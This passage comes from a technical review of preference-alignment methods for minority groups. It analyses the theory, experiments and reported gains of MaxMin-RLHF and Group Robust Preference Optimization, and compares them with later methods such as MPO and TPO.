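This equation is false in general because differences in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose three groups of equal size choose the first answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.5, so a reward model fitted to the pool matches the middle group exactly. But the sum on the right is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.27, so the lemma wrongly implies that the middle group's reward is mismatched. The proof dropped the absolute value in the definition of the distance. With the absolute value, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from the pool, but the argument needed a lower bound.

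The July 2024 conference version still contained the error. In the December revision, Chakraborty and colleagues thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for pointing it out. The corrected bound uses a single distance $\epsilon$ instead of the sum, and with two groups $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. One way to obtain a valid bound is to compare group $u$ with the mixture of all the other groups, $p_{-u}$:

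$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p)=(1-\eta_u)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_{-u}).$$

A group is therefore far from the pool if it supplies little of the data and its preferences differ from those of everyone else combined. A small group whose preferences fall in the middle of the range may lose nothing. With only two groups, as in all of the paper's experiments, the old and new formulas agree, so the error has no effect. In the 80/20 example, the minority's distance from the pool is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the majority's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

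### From a wrong reward to a worse policy

The theorem concerns the alignment gap. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, minus the KL penalty. The gap is the difference between the best policy for that group, $\pi_u^*$, and the policy that standard RLHF produces:

$$\text{Gap}_u=F_u(\pi_u^*)-F_u(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{4L_\pi\beta^2}\,\lVert\phi^*-\phi_u^*\rVert^2 .$$

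The theorem as printed omits the square, but the proof requires it. Combined with the lemma, it implies that the guaranteed gap grows with the square of the group's distance from the pool. The other terms determine how strong the guarantee is:

- $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the response features. It is zero, and the bound is empty, if some change in $\phi$ leaves every reward the same.
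- $L_\pi$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is a lower limit on the probability of any response. A language model gives most strings of words a probability close to zero, so $c$ is tiny and the guaranteed gap can be far smaller than the real one.
- $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A weaker penalty raises the bound through $1/\beta^2$, but it also lets the policy make unpopular responses even rarer, which lowers $c$.

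These constants are unreliable anyway, because the proof leaves out the factor that makes the optimal policy's probabilities add up to one. With two groups and two answers, the gap is easier to calculate directly. The form of the optimal policy implies that a group's gap under any policy $\pi$ is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*)$. The table uses the 80/20 example with $\beta=1$ and two answers that start out equally likely. It compares standard RLHF with a policy that gives each answer half the time, which is the max-min choice if each group's rewards for the two answers are 1.1 and −1.1.

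| Policy | Majority's answer given | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 74% of the time | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Max-min | 50% of the time | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under standard RLHF, the minority's gap is about eleven times the majority's. The max-min policy cuts the minority's gap by more than half, but raises the majority's gap fivefold and the weighted average gap from 0.31 to 0.51.

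### What the impossibility result covers

Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for aligning a model with diverse preferences through a single reward. The table shows that the max-min policy also leaves a gap. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can have a gap of zero for both, however many reward models the developer fits. The theorem compares standard RLHF with a model tailored to each group, and MaxMin-RLHF doesn't produce tailored models either.

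Nor is the problem that one reward function cannot express a fair compromise. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) proved that once each group's rewards have been normalized, the max-min policy has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\lambda_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the best policy for group $k$ and the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one. Ordinary RLHF would produce the same policy from a single reward, the sum of the groups' normalized rewards with weights $\lambda_k$. The harm described in the theorem comes from fitting one reward to pooled comparisons, in which each group's influence depends on how much data it supplied. A developer who knew the right weights could train on one reward, but finding them requires some knowledge of what each group wants, and the pooled fit discards that.

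### Sorting annotators by their choices

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Preference datasets rarely record traits such as religion or political views, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from the comparisons. They use a version of expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for data that come from several unknown sources. The developer chooses the number of clusters, starts with one reward model for each, and then alternates between two steps until the clusters stop changing.

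In the first step, each annotator $h$ joins the cluster whose reward model gives the highest probability to all the choices that $h$ made:

$$u(h)=\arg\max_u\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\,\text{from}\,h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the second step, the developer refits each reward model with the usual loss, using only the comparisons from annotators in its cluster. After refitting, another cluster's model may fit some annotators' choices better than their own cluster's model does, and those annotators move to that cluster in the next round.

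The procedure multiplies the probabilities of each annotator's choices, so the number of comparisons per person matters. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5. The first model's likelihood is only 1.4 times the second's after one comparison, but about 29 times after ten. The procedure therefore needs several judgments from each annotator and a record of who made them, but no other information about the person.

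MaxMin-RLHF assigns each annotator entirely to one cluster, even if two reward models explain that person's choices almost equally well. The usual form of expectation-maximization would divide such a person between the clusters in proportion to the probabilities. Someone who answers at random is also assigned to a cluster and adds noise to it, but this is less damaging than in Hashimoto and colleagues' form of DRO, where a random answer with a high loss gets extra weight.

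The number of clusters matters more. If three groups supply 60%, 35% and 5% of the comparisons and the developer asks for two clusters, the smallest group may end up in a cluster with one of the others. If it joins the 35% group, it makes up only an eighth of that cluster, and the cluster's reward model pools both groups' preferences. The max-min step could then protect the 35% group but leave the smallest group as badly served as before.

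The clusters also may not match the groups that people worry about. If members of an ethnic minority have varied tastes in chatbot answers, the procedure will spread them over several clusters, and the method will not protect the minority as a group. It protects people with unusual preferences, if there are enough of them to form a cluster.

### Training for the group with the lowest reward

With a reward model $r_u$ for each cluster, the goal is

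$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it has no effect on which group is worst off. Training repeats three operations:

1. Generate responses with the current policy and estimate each group's average reward.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Change the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

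For the last operation, Chakraborty and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Standard RLHF already used PPO, so MaxMin-RLHF changes only which reward model PPO uses at each step.

Suppose two groups have average rewards of 1.0 and 1.2. The first update trains for the group at 1.0. If it raises that group's reward to 1.3 and lowers the other's to 1.1, the next update trains for the other group. When the groups want opposite things, training keeps switching between them near the point where their rewards are equal. Both rewards can rise if one response can please both groups, because each update then raises one reward without lowering the other much.

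MaxMin-RLHF puts all the weight on one group at every step, whereas Group DRO shifts the weights gradually to keep training stable. Chakraborty and colleagues did not prove that their procedure converges, but they suggested that a proof could build on earlier work on reinforcement learning with general utilities, in which the objective doesn't have to be a sum of rewards. Wang and colleagues later described training with several competing rewards as unstable, and as computationally demanding because it requires several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning.

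To explain why the objective protects a minority, the first version of MaxMin-RLHF describes users who each want the policy to reach a different goal. If the policy never reaches one user's goal, that user's reward is zero and so is the minimum. A max-min policy must therefore reach every goal some of the time, even if one is worth far more than another. This protection can take much more reward from one group than it gives another. Suppose the policy can reach only one of two goals at a time, and the first is worth 10 to one group while the second is worth 1 to the other. Always choosing the first goal gives the groups 10 and 0. The max-min policy chooses it one time in eleven, which gives each group an average of 0.91, a loss of 9.09 for the first group and a gain of 0.91 for the second.

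### Deriving the objective from group DRO

The February 2024 version also derives the max-min objective from distributionally robust optimization. DRO normally protects against uncertainty about the data. Chakraborty and colleagues apply it to uncertainty about the reward function, so the developer looks for the policy with the best result under the least favorable reward in a set $\mathcal Q$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

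A very large $\mathcal Q$ would include rewards that no real person has, which would make the policy too cautious. Citing Sagawa and colleagues, "MaxMin-RLHF" restricts the set to mixtures of the groups' rewards, $\sum_u\delta_u r_u$, with non-negative weights that add up to one. A policy's expected reward under a mixture is the same weighted average of its expected rewards for each group, so, as in group DRO, the worst case puts all the weight on the worst-off group. The minimum over mixtures therefore equals the minimum over groups, and the DRO problem becomes the MaxMin-RLHF objective.

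The derivation, which the conference version omits, shows that the two objectives have the same form, but it does not extend to MaxMin-RLHF the guarantees of group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proved for convex losses and gradually changing weights. The uncertainty is also narrower in MaxMin-RLHF, which averages every group's reward over the same prompts, whereas in group DRO each group has its own examples. If low-income students ask most of the questions about financial aid, the model's reward for their group still depends mainly on what everyone else asks.

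### A test with compatible preferences

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. The majority's comparisons made up 80% of the data and favored whichever of two texts a sentiment classifier rated more positive, while the minority's always favored the shorter text. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews and ignored length. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

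The result confirms that separate reward models can preserve a preference that pooling hides. It provides little evidence about groups in conflict, because Chakraborty and colleagues designed each group to be indifferent to what the other wanted. The chosen and rejected texts were about equally long in the majority's comparisons and about equally positive in the minority's, so a short, enthusiastic review would satisfy both groups. Adding the two rewards together, with enough weight on brevity, might have worked just as well.

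Wang and colleagues repeated the task with LLaMA 3.2-3B, a newer and larger model, and evaluated it on 400 prompts. This time the model trained on a single reward did not learn to write positive reviews, the opposite of the earlier failure. Which group loses from pooling may depend on the model and on which preference the reward model learns more easily, as well as on the groups' shares of the data. Their own method gave a weight of 0.386 to the policy trained for positive sentiment and the rest to the one trained for brevity.

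### Annotators simulated by GPT-4

For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, following instructions that an earlier research team had written for work on personalized models. There were three pairs of groups:

- The first pair wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
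- The second pair wanted answers that were concise, or very informative with all the background.
- The third pair wanted answers that were friendly and funny, or unfriendly.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering procedure sorted the 60 training users from a pair of groups into two clusters. After four rounds, it had placed every user correctly.

This was an easy clustering problem because the developer had specified the true number of groups, and the groups were equally large and had sharply different instructions. All 40 users in a group followed the same instruction, so they were more like copies of one annotator than 40 people with something in common. Real annotators may agree with one group about length and with another about tone. The experiment also did not test whether the procedure can find a group that makes up only a tenth of the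 users, which is the situation that motivates the method.

In the first pair of groups, the majority wanted simple answers and the minority wanted expert ones. To measure the harm from pooling their preferences, MaxMin-RLHF trained single reward models on data with different proportions of users from each group. The table shows how often each model predicted a choice correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, both groups |
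|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the majority rises by much less. About three quarters of the minority's decline happens as the ratio of majority to minority data goes from 1:1 to 2:1, so even a group that supplies a third of the data can lose nearly all its influence on the reward model.

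The last column weights both groups equally. If a developer tested the 10:1 model on data with the same proportions as the training data, its accuracy would be (10 × 71.6 + 42.0)/11, or 68.9%. That is slightly higher than the balanced model's 68.6%, so ordinary testing would reveal no problem.

### The win rates and the 33% gain

For the main results, GPT-4 judged each finished policy's answers to 50 prompts against those of the original Tulu2-7B. The win rate is the percentage of these comparisons that the finished policy won. When the proportions were unequal, the second group in each pair was the minority.

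| Simulated group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 2:1 | Single reward, 6:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answers | 57.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| Expert answers | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise answers | 54.5 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Informative answers | 56.0 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| Friendly answers | 57.8 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
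| Unfriendly answers | 55.6 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |

In the abstract of the first version, Chakraborty and colleagues reported an improvement of over 33% for minority groups "without compromising the performance of majority groups". The 33% figure matches the rise for expert answers from 45.08% with a 10:1 single reward to 60.00% with MaxMin-RLHF, a relative gain of 33%. The other two minorities had relative gains of 22% and 23%, so the figure describes the best of three results. The abstract also gave an average improvement of more than 16%. Averaged over both groups, the relative gain over the 10:1 model is 17% for the first pair, 11% for the second and 12% for the third. The abstract of the conference version contains neither figure.

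The 10:1 models are also a poor baseline because comparing MaxMin-RLHF with them mixes the effect of the method with the effect of balanced data. MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal numbers of users in each group, while the 10:1 models learned from data with ten times as many majority users. The 1:1 models are closer to a fair test. Compared with them, MaxMin-RLHF gains 8.0 points for expert answers, 2.0 for informative answers, 2.9 for unfriendly answers, and between 0.8 and 1.9 for the other three groups. Balancing the data could account for most of the minority's improvement over the 10:1 model on informative and unfriendly answers, where the 1:1 model already achieves 80% and 72% of the gain, but for less than half of it on expert answers.

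With 50 prompts, each judged once, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences from the 1:1 models could easily be due to chance. The win rate for expert answers also rises from 44.0% to 48.0% when the minority's share of users falls from a third to a seventh, which suggests noise of at least a few points. Still, MaxMin-RLHF beats the 1:1 model for all six groups, which is some evidence of a real but probably small advantage.

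Both groups in every pair gain, which is odd because a single answer can't be both friendly and unfriendly. A policy that serves one group better should usually serve the other worse. The judge may have rewarded general quality as well as each group's preference, or the groups may have agreed on many comparisons. Either would explain why protecting the minority harmed the majority so little, but neither is guaranteed with real people who disagree about politics or religion.

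### Separating the max-min rule from the separate rewards

MaxMin-RLHF differs from standard RLHF by fitting several reward models and training the policy to maximize the lowest reward among them. Chakraborty and colleagues compared it only with single reward models, so we can't tell from their results how much the max-min rule contributes. A comparison with a policy trained on the average of the two groups' rewards would have been informative, since the average also gives both groups equal weight.

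Wang and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B model. They used three objectives as the groups: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They compared MaxMin-RLHF with their own method, MPO, and with Reward Soups, which combines separately trained models with equal weights. MPO has the same max-min goal as MaxMin-RLHF, but it combines separately trained policies using the formula above and estimates only the weights, without further reinforcement learning. The table shows each method's lowest win rate among the three objectives, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

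| Method | Weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.1$) | Strong KL penalty ($\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF had the lowest score in both columns, although it was designed to raise this score. With both penalties, its weakest objective was helpfulness, on which it did worse than the untrained model. MPO has the same max-min goal and did best, so the goal itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A more likely explanation is that MaxMin-RLHF maximizes reward-model scores, and the group that is worst off by those scores may not be worst off according to the judges. The test also doesn't isolate the training algorithm, because Wang and colleagues gave MaxMin-RLHF three publicly available reward models, while the other two methods used policies that Wang and colleagues had trained with DPO on the comparison data.

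With the weak penalty, MPO gave the policy trained for humor a weight of almost zero. The policy trained for harmlessness already scored well on humor, so raising the lowest reward did not require the humor policy. A max-min method can thus give no weight to one group's reward if another group's preferences serve the first group well enough.

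## Group Robust Preference Optimization: reweighting groups during training, May 2024

Three months after MaxMin-RLHF, Ramesh and colleagues released Group Robust Preference Optimization, which also trains for the worst-off group but without fitting reward models. It applies the DPO loss to each group's comparisons separately and gives more weight to groups whose losses have been high. The paper abbreviates the method as GRPO, which now usually means Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm. The method solves a different problem from MaxMin-RLHF, because every prompt states which group the answer is for.

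### The loss of the worst group

The method needs a group label for every comparison. The developer adds the label to the prompt, as an index or a short description, and $x_g$ stands for prompt $x$ with the label of group $g$. If $\mathcal D_g$ contains the group's comparisons, Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GR}}(\pi)=\max_{g}\;\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g).$$

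As in group DRO, the largest loss equals the loss of the worst mixture of groups, so the problem becomes a game between the policy and a set of group weights $\alpha_g$ that add up to one:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_{g=1}^{K}\alpha_g\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g).$$

Training updates the policy to lower the weighted loss, while shifting weight toward the groups whose loss remains high. The groups can also be topics, such as mathematics and physics, in which case training focuses on the topic with the highest loss.

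DPO has a weakness when the data record only one verdict for each pair of answers. Its loss keeps falling as the policy widens the gap

$$h_\pi(x_g,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)},$$

so training can push the probability of the losing answer toward zero however large $\beta$ is. Azar and others had proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap instead. Ramesh and colleagues made a group-robust version of that too:

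$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\;\mathbb E_{(x_g,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D_g}\Big[\big(h_\pi(x_g,y_w,y_l)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2\Big].$$

With $\beta=0.01$, the target gap is 50. At the start of training, the policy has a gap of 0, so its loss is 2,500. This is why IPO losses look so large next to DPO losses.

### One change to the group DRO update

Sagawa and colleagues had given every group the same chance of supplying the next training example. Ramesh and colleagues instead draw a comparison at random from the pooled data, so a group with $N_g$ of the $N$ comparisons comes up with probability $N_g/N$. To keep large groups from dominating, they multiply the loss by $N/N_g$ in both updates:

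$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\,\exp\!\Big(\eta_\alpha\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\alpha_g\nabla_\theta\ell .$$

The rest, including the rescaling of the weights between the two updates, is the same as in group DRO.

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, and the step size $\eta_\alpha$ is 0.1. One group supplies 200 of the 1,000 comparisons and the other supplies 800. The table shows what happens when the algorithm draws a comparison with a loss of 0.7 from one group or the other.

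| | Drawn from the group of 200 | Drawn from the group of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this draw | 20% | 80% |
| Correction $N/N_g$ | 5 | 1.25 |
| Group's new weight | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Multiplier on the policy update | 2.9 | 0.65 |

The smaller group's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.1\times5\times0.7}=1.42$, from 0.5 to 0.71, and rescaling brings it to 0.59. The smaller group comes up a quarter as often but counts about four times as much when it does, so over many steps the two groups have about equal influence if their losses are equal.

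DPO gives more weight to comparisons that the policy ranks wrongly, and this weight is multiplied by the group's weight. A comparison that the policy gets wrong by a reward difference of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one it gets right by the same difference, and doubling the group's weight doubles both. Because the group weights depend on accumulated losses, a group that did badly early on keeps a high weight for some time after it has caught up.

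The correction makes updates to small groups' weights rare and large. For a group with 1% of the data, the correction factor is 100. With a step size of 0.1, a single comparison with a loss of 3 would multiply that group's weight by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Developers therefore have to choose much smaller steps when one group is tiny.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the expected worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and bounded, that it changes at a limited rate, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. These conditions hold for DPO if the starting policy is uniform and the trained policy is log-linear, which means it gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}$ for fixed features $\phi$. Fine-tuning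 only the last layer of a language model produces a log-linear policy. With such a policy, the game also has an equilibrium, where changing only the policy cannot lower the loss and changing only the weights cannot raise it.

The number of steps the bound requires grows in proportion to $N/\min_g N_g$, so the guarantee weakens as the smallest group shrinks. Ramesh and colleagues also analyze the version that samples groups equally. Its bound replaces this ratio with the number of groups $K$, which is never larger. If there are two groups and one supplies 1% of the data, the bound for equal sampling requires one fiftieth as many steps. They still recommend sampling by size because they found it the most numerically stable.

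### What changes when the prompt names the group

Ramesh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether social media platforms should enforce stricter regulations. The majority prefers the answer yes, the minority prefers no, and ordinary training favors the majority. But a model given the group's name in the prompt can answer yes for one group and no for the other. In slides for their conference talk, they call such a model a "group conditioned language policy".

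A lemma in Ramesh and colleagues' appendix makes the consequence precise. They consider a policy that maximizes the lowest group reward, with the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb E_{x_g}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_g)}\,r(x_g,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_g)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_g)\big)\Big].$$

The solution is $\pi^*(y\mid x_g)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_g)\,e^{r(x_g,y)/\beta}$, the same policy that ordinary RLHF would choose given the same rewards. The same question with two different group labels counts as two prompts, and an unrestricted policy can answer each in the best way for that group. No other policy does better for any group, so the ordinary solution also has the highest possible minimum across groups. Other policies can tie with it, because making a better-off group somewhat worse off doesn't change the minimum. Ramesh and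 colleagues conclude that adding a worst-group objective to the policy step brings no benefit, and they put it in the preference loss instead.

Each group's DPO loss depends only on how the policy answers prompts with that group's label. A policy that could fit every group as well as possible would therefore minimize both the average loss and the largest loss, whatever the weights. The same is true of the networks with zero training loss that Sagawa and colleagues studied, but here the loss doesn't have to reach zero. Reweighting can matter only if something stops the policy from fitting every group this well, such as too few parameters or a training run that ends early.

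In Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, the groups are hidden and the policy receives only the prompt, so every group gets the same answer. The three answers from the first section show the difference. A is worth 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, B is the reverse, and C is worth 0.6 to both.

| Situation | Majority receives | Minority receives | Value to majority | Value to minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
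| Prompt names the group, both groups learned well | A | B | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt names the group, minority learned badly | A | B 60% of the time, otherwise A | 1 | 0.6 |
| Same answer for all, highest average | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| Same answer for all, max-min | C | C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The minority gets 0.6 in both the second and the fourth row, but for different reasons. In the second row, the model has not learned what the minority wants. Giving the minority's comparisons more weight can raise its value to 1 without taking anything from the majority. In the fourth row, the model may predict both groups' preferences perfectly. Training cannot give the minority more without taking something from the majority, so the developer has to decide how much each group should give up. Group Robust Preference Optimization corrects the unequal error in the second row, and MaxMin-RLHF settles the conflict between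 preferences in the fourth.

A developer could use the group-robust loss without putting the labels in the prompts, but it would be a poor way to find a compromise. Suppose annotators compare every pair of the three answers and always choose the one worth more to them. The majority ranks them A, C, B and the minority B, C, A, so the groups disagree about every pair. The largest group loss is then lowest when the policy shows no preference between any two answers, as with minimax prediction of opposite preferences in the second section, so training does not change the starting model. If that model gives each answer a third of the time, each group gets an average of 0.53. A max-min policy computed from the values in the table would choose C and give each group 0.6.

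Group Robust Preference Optimization also requires someone to state the user's group each time the model answers. It is not designed for users who keep their group private or who belong to two groups that want different things. Group DRO and MaxMin-RLHF don't have this requirement. In group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues use group labels during training but do not give them to the finished model.

### Tests with artificial groups

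Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem. A state is a point in a square, the policy chooses one of eight actions, and a reward formula determines which of two actions each group prefers. The policy is log-linear with four parameters and learns from 300 comparisons. They tested group-robust DPO and IPO against the ordinary versions and against versions that weight each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. These weights make both groups count equally but do not change with the groups' losses.

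In one setting, the groups supplied 20% and 80% of the data. In another, they were equally large, but one was harder to learn because its comparisons were between neighboring actions with similar rewards, while the other's were between actions far apart. A third setting combined both differences. Averaged over 20 runs, the robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss in all three settings. Equal weighting did almost as well when only size differed, but clearly worse when difficulty differed too, because it corrects only for the amount of data.

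The experiments also measured reward error, the reward a group loses when the policy picks the action it considers best instead of the one that is best for the group. The larger of the two groups' reward errors was also lower with the robust methods.

But both groups in this main test have the same preferences. The reward formula multiplies a list of four features by a list of four parameters, and for the second group the entries in both lists are swapped. The swaps cancel, so every action has the same reward for both groups in every state. The policy, however, has only one list of parameters for both orderings of the features, so if it fits one group exactly, it fits the other badly. A policy with separate parameters for each group could fit both perfectly, so the experiment is a clear example of unequal error caused by a model that is too small.

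A test in the appendix comes closer to conflicting preferences. Both groups have the same features and only the reward parameters are swapped, so the groups want different actions in some states and the policy cannot tell which group it is serving. When the groups differed in difficulty, robust DPO still had the lowest reward error. Robust IPO lowered the worst-group loss, which is its training objective, but had a higher reward error than ordinary IPO, so the worst-off group got worse actions. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When the groups differed only in size, robust IPO gave exactly the same result as equal weighting.

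### Survey answers from five countries

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on real opinions using GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. It records what percentage of people in a country chose each option. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on answers from five countries.

| Country | Examples | Share of the data | Correction $N/N_g$ |
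|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 22.5% | 4.4 |
| Egypt | 570 | 22.4% | 4.5 |
| India | 376 | 14.8% | 6.8 |
| China | 309 | 12.2% | 8.2 |
| Japan | 712 | 28.0% | 3.6 |

The prompt asked for the opinion of people in a named country and listed the options. Ramesh and colleagues first trained the model to give each country's most popular answer, then trained it on comparisons in which that answer beat another option chosen at random. They applied LoRA to every layer, training small added matrices instead of the model's own parameters, so the convergence proof does not cover this test. They set the step size for the group weights to 0.0000005, which is reasonable given how large IPO losses are. With a loss of 2,000, one example from Egypt raises Egypt's weight by about 0.4%.

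Over five runs, robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO and ranked more pairs correctly for the country with the lowest accuracy. It also narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst countries. The paper gives these results only as graphs. The graph of worst-group accuracy has marks at 70% and 75%, so the improvement is probably a few percentage points. About a tenth of the data was used for testing, roughly 31 examples for China and 71 for Japan, so a single answer can change a country's accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

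The training weights rose for the second and fifth countries and fell for the other three. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these two are Egypt and Japan, and Japan has the most data of the five. The model already did worse on both before preference training, so Ramesh and colleagues suspect that their answers are harder for Gemma to predict. Giving all five countries equal weight would have lowered Japan's share from 28% to 20%, so a method that responds to losses has an advantage here over one that only corrects for group size. This was rarely true in the image tests of group DRO. The paper doesn't include equal weighting in the survey test, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

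Ordinary IPO is also a slightly unfair baseline. Its training schedule reduced the learning rate when the average loss on held-out data stopped improving, while robust IPO's schedule used the worst group's loss. Idrissi and colleagues had found that much of group DRO's worst-group accuracy came from choosing models by their worst-group performance, so some of robust IPO's improvement may come from the schedule rather than the group weights.

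The test requires no trade-off between countries, because the model can answer as Egypt in one prompt and as Japan in the next. The training data, however, leave out disagreement within a country. Suppose 45% of Nigerians choose one option, 40% a second and 15% a third. The first option wins every comparison, just as it would if 95% had chosen it. Ramesh and colleagues describe the goal as matching each country's distribution of answers, but a model trained this way learns which answer is most popular. The 40% have no more influence on it than the minority has on pooled RLHF.

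### Limiting the weight of the worst group

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective may be too cautious and may lower average performance. They therefore offer a version that mixes the two kinds of loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\chi}(\pi)=(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g)+\chi\,\max_g\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal D_g).$$

The developer chooses the fixed weights $\mu_g$, for example equal ones, and a number $\chi$ between 0 and 1. Each group's total weight is then $(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g$. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi=0.4$, each group's total weight stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so no group loses all its influence. In the artificial problem, increasing $\chi$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss. "Group Robust Preference Optimization" leaves open how to choose $\chi$ for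 a real application.

The trade-off exists because a policy with four parameters can't fit both groups. For an unrestricted policy that sees the group labels, the same solution would be best for every value of $\chi$. How much a developer gives up by protecting the worst-off group therefore depends on model size and training length as well as on what the groups want. With MaxMin-RLHF, a larger model would not remove the trade-off, because both groups still have to get the same answer.

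Both versions of the paper state that the method offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty. The conference version adds that improving results for the worst group often worsens them for the average or the best group. It notes that the method needs known groups, and suggests clustering or expert advice where they are unknown. Clusters would be awkward here because a developer would have to assign each new user to one before the model could answer.

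A later comparison found very little benefit. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) presents a form of DPO that guards against changes in the mix of groups, the wording of prompts and the preferences themselves. One variant guards only against changes in the mix of groups. Jian and Yang treat this variant as equivalent to Group Robust Preference Optimization, although it also limits how far the weights can move from the groups' shares of the data. They sorted texts from an emotion dataset into six clusters and measured accuracy on the worst cluster.

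| Model and test data | Ordinary DPO | Group weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, same mix as in training | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, changed mix | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, same mix as in training | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, changed mix | 83.4% | 83.4% |

On Qwen with a changed mix, the variant that guards only against altered prompts reached 80.4%, and all three protections together reached 81.7%. The clusters contain similar texts and the preferences came from simulated rewards, so the test provides little evidence about groups of people. It shows that a cluster can do worst for reasons that group weights barely affect, even when the mix of groups changes, which is the problem those weights are meant to handle.

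## Max-min compared with other ways of weighing groups

MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy for the group with the lowest reward, so it has to compare rewards across groups. But people's choices between answers don't put those rewards on a common scale. Other rules for weighing groups depend on the scale in different ways, and researchers have proved limits on what any method can guarantee when it learns only from choices.

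### Rewards without a common scale

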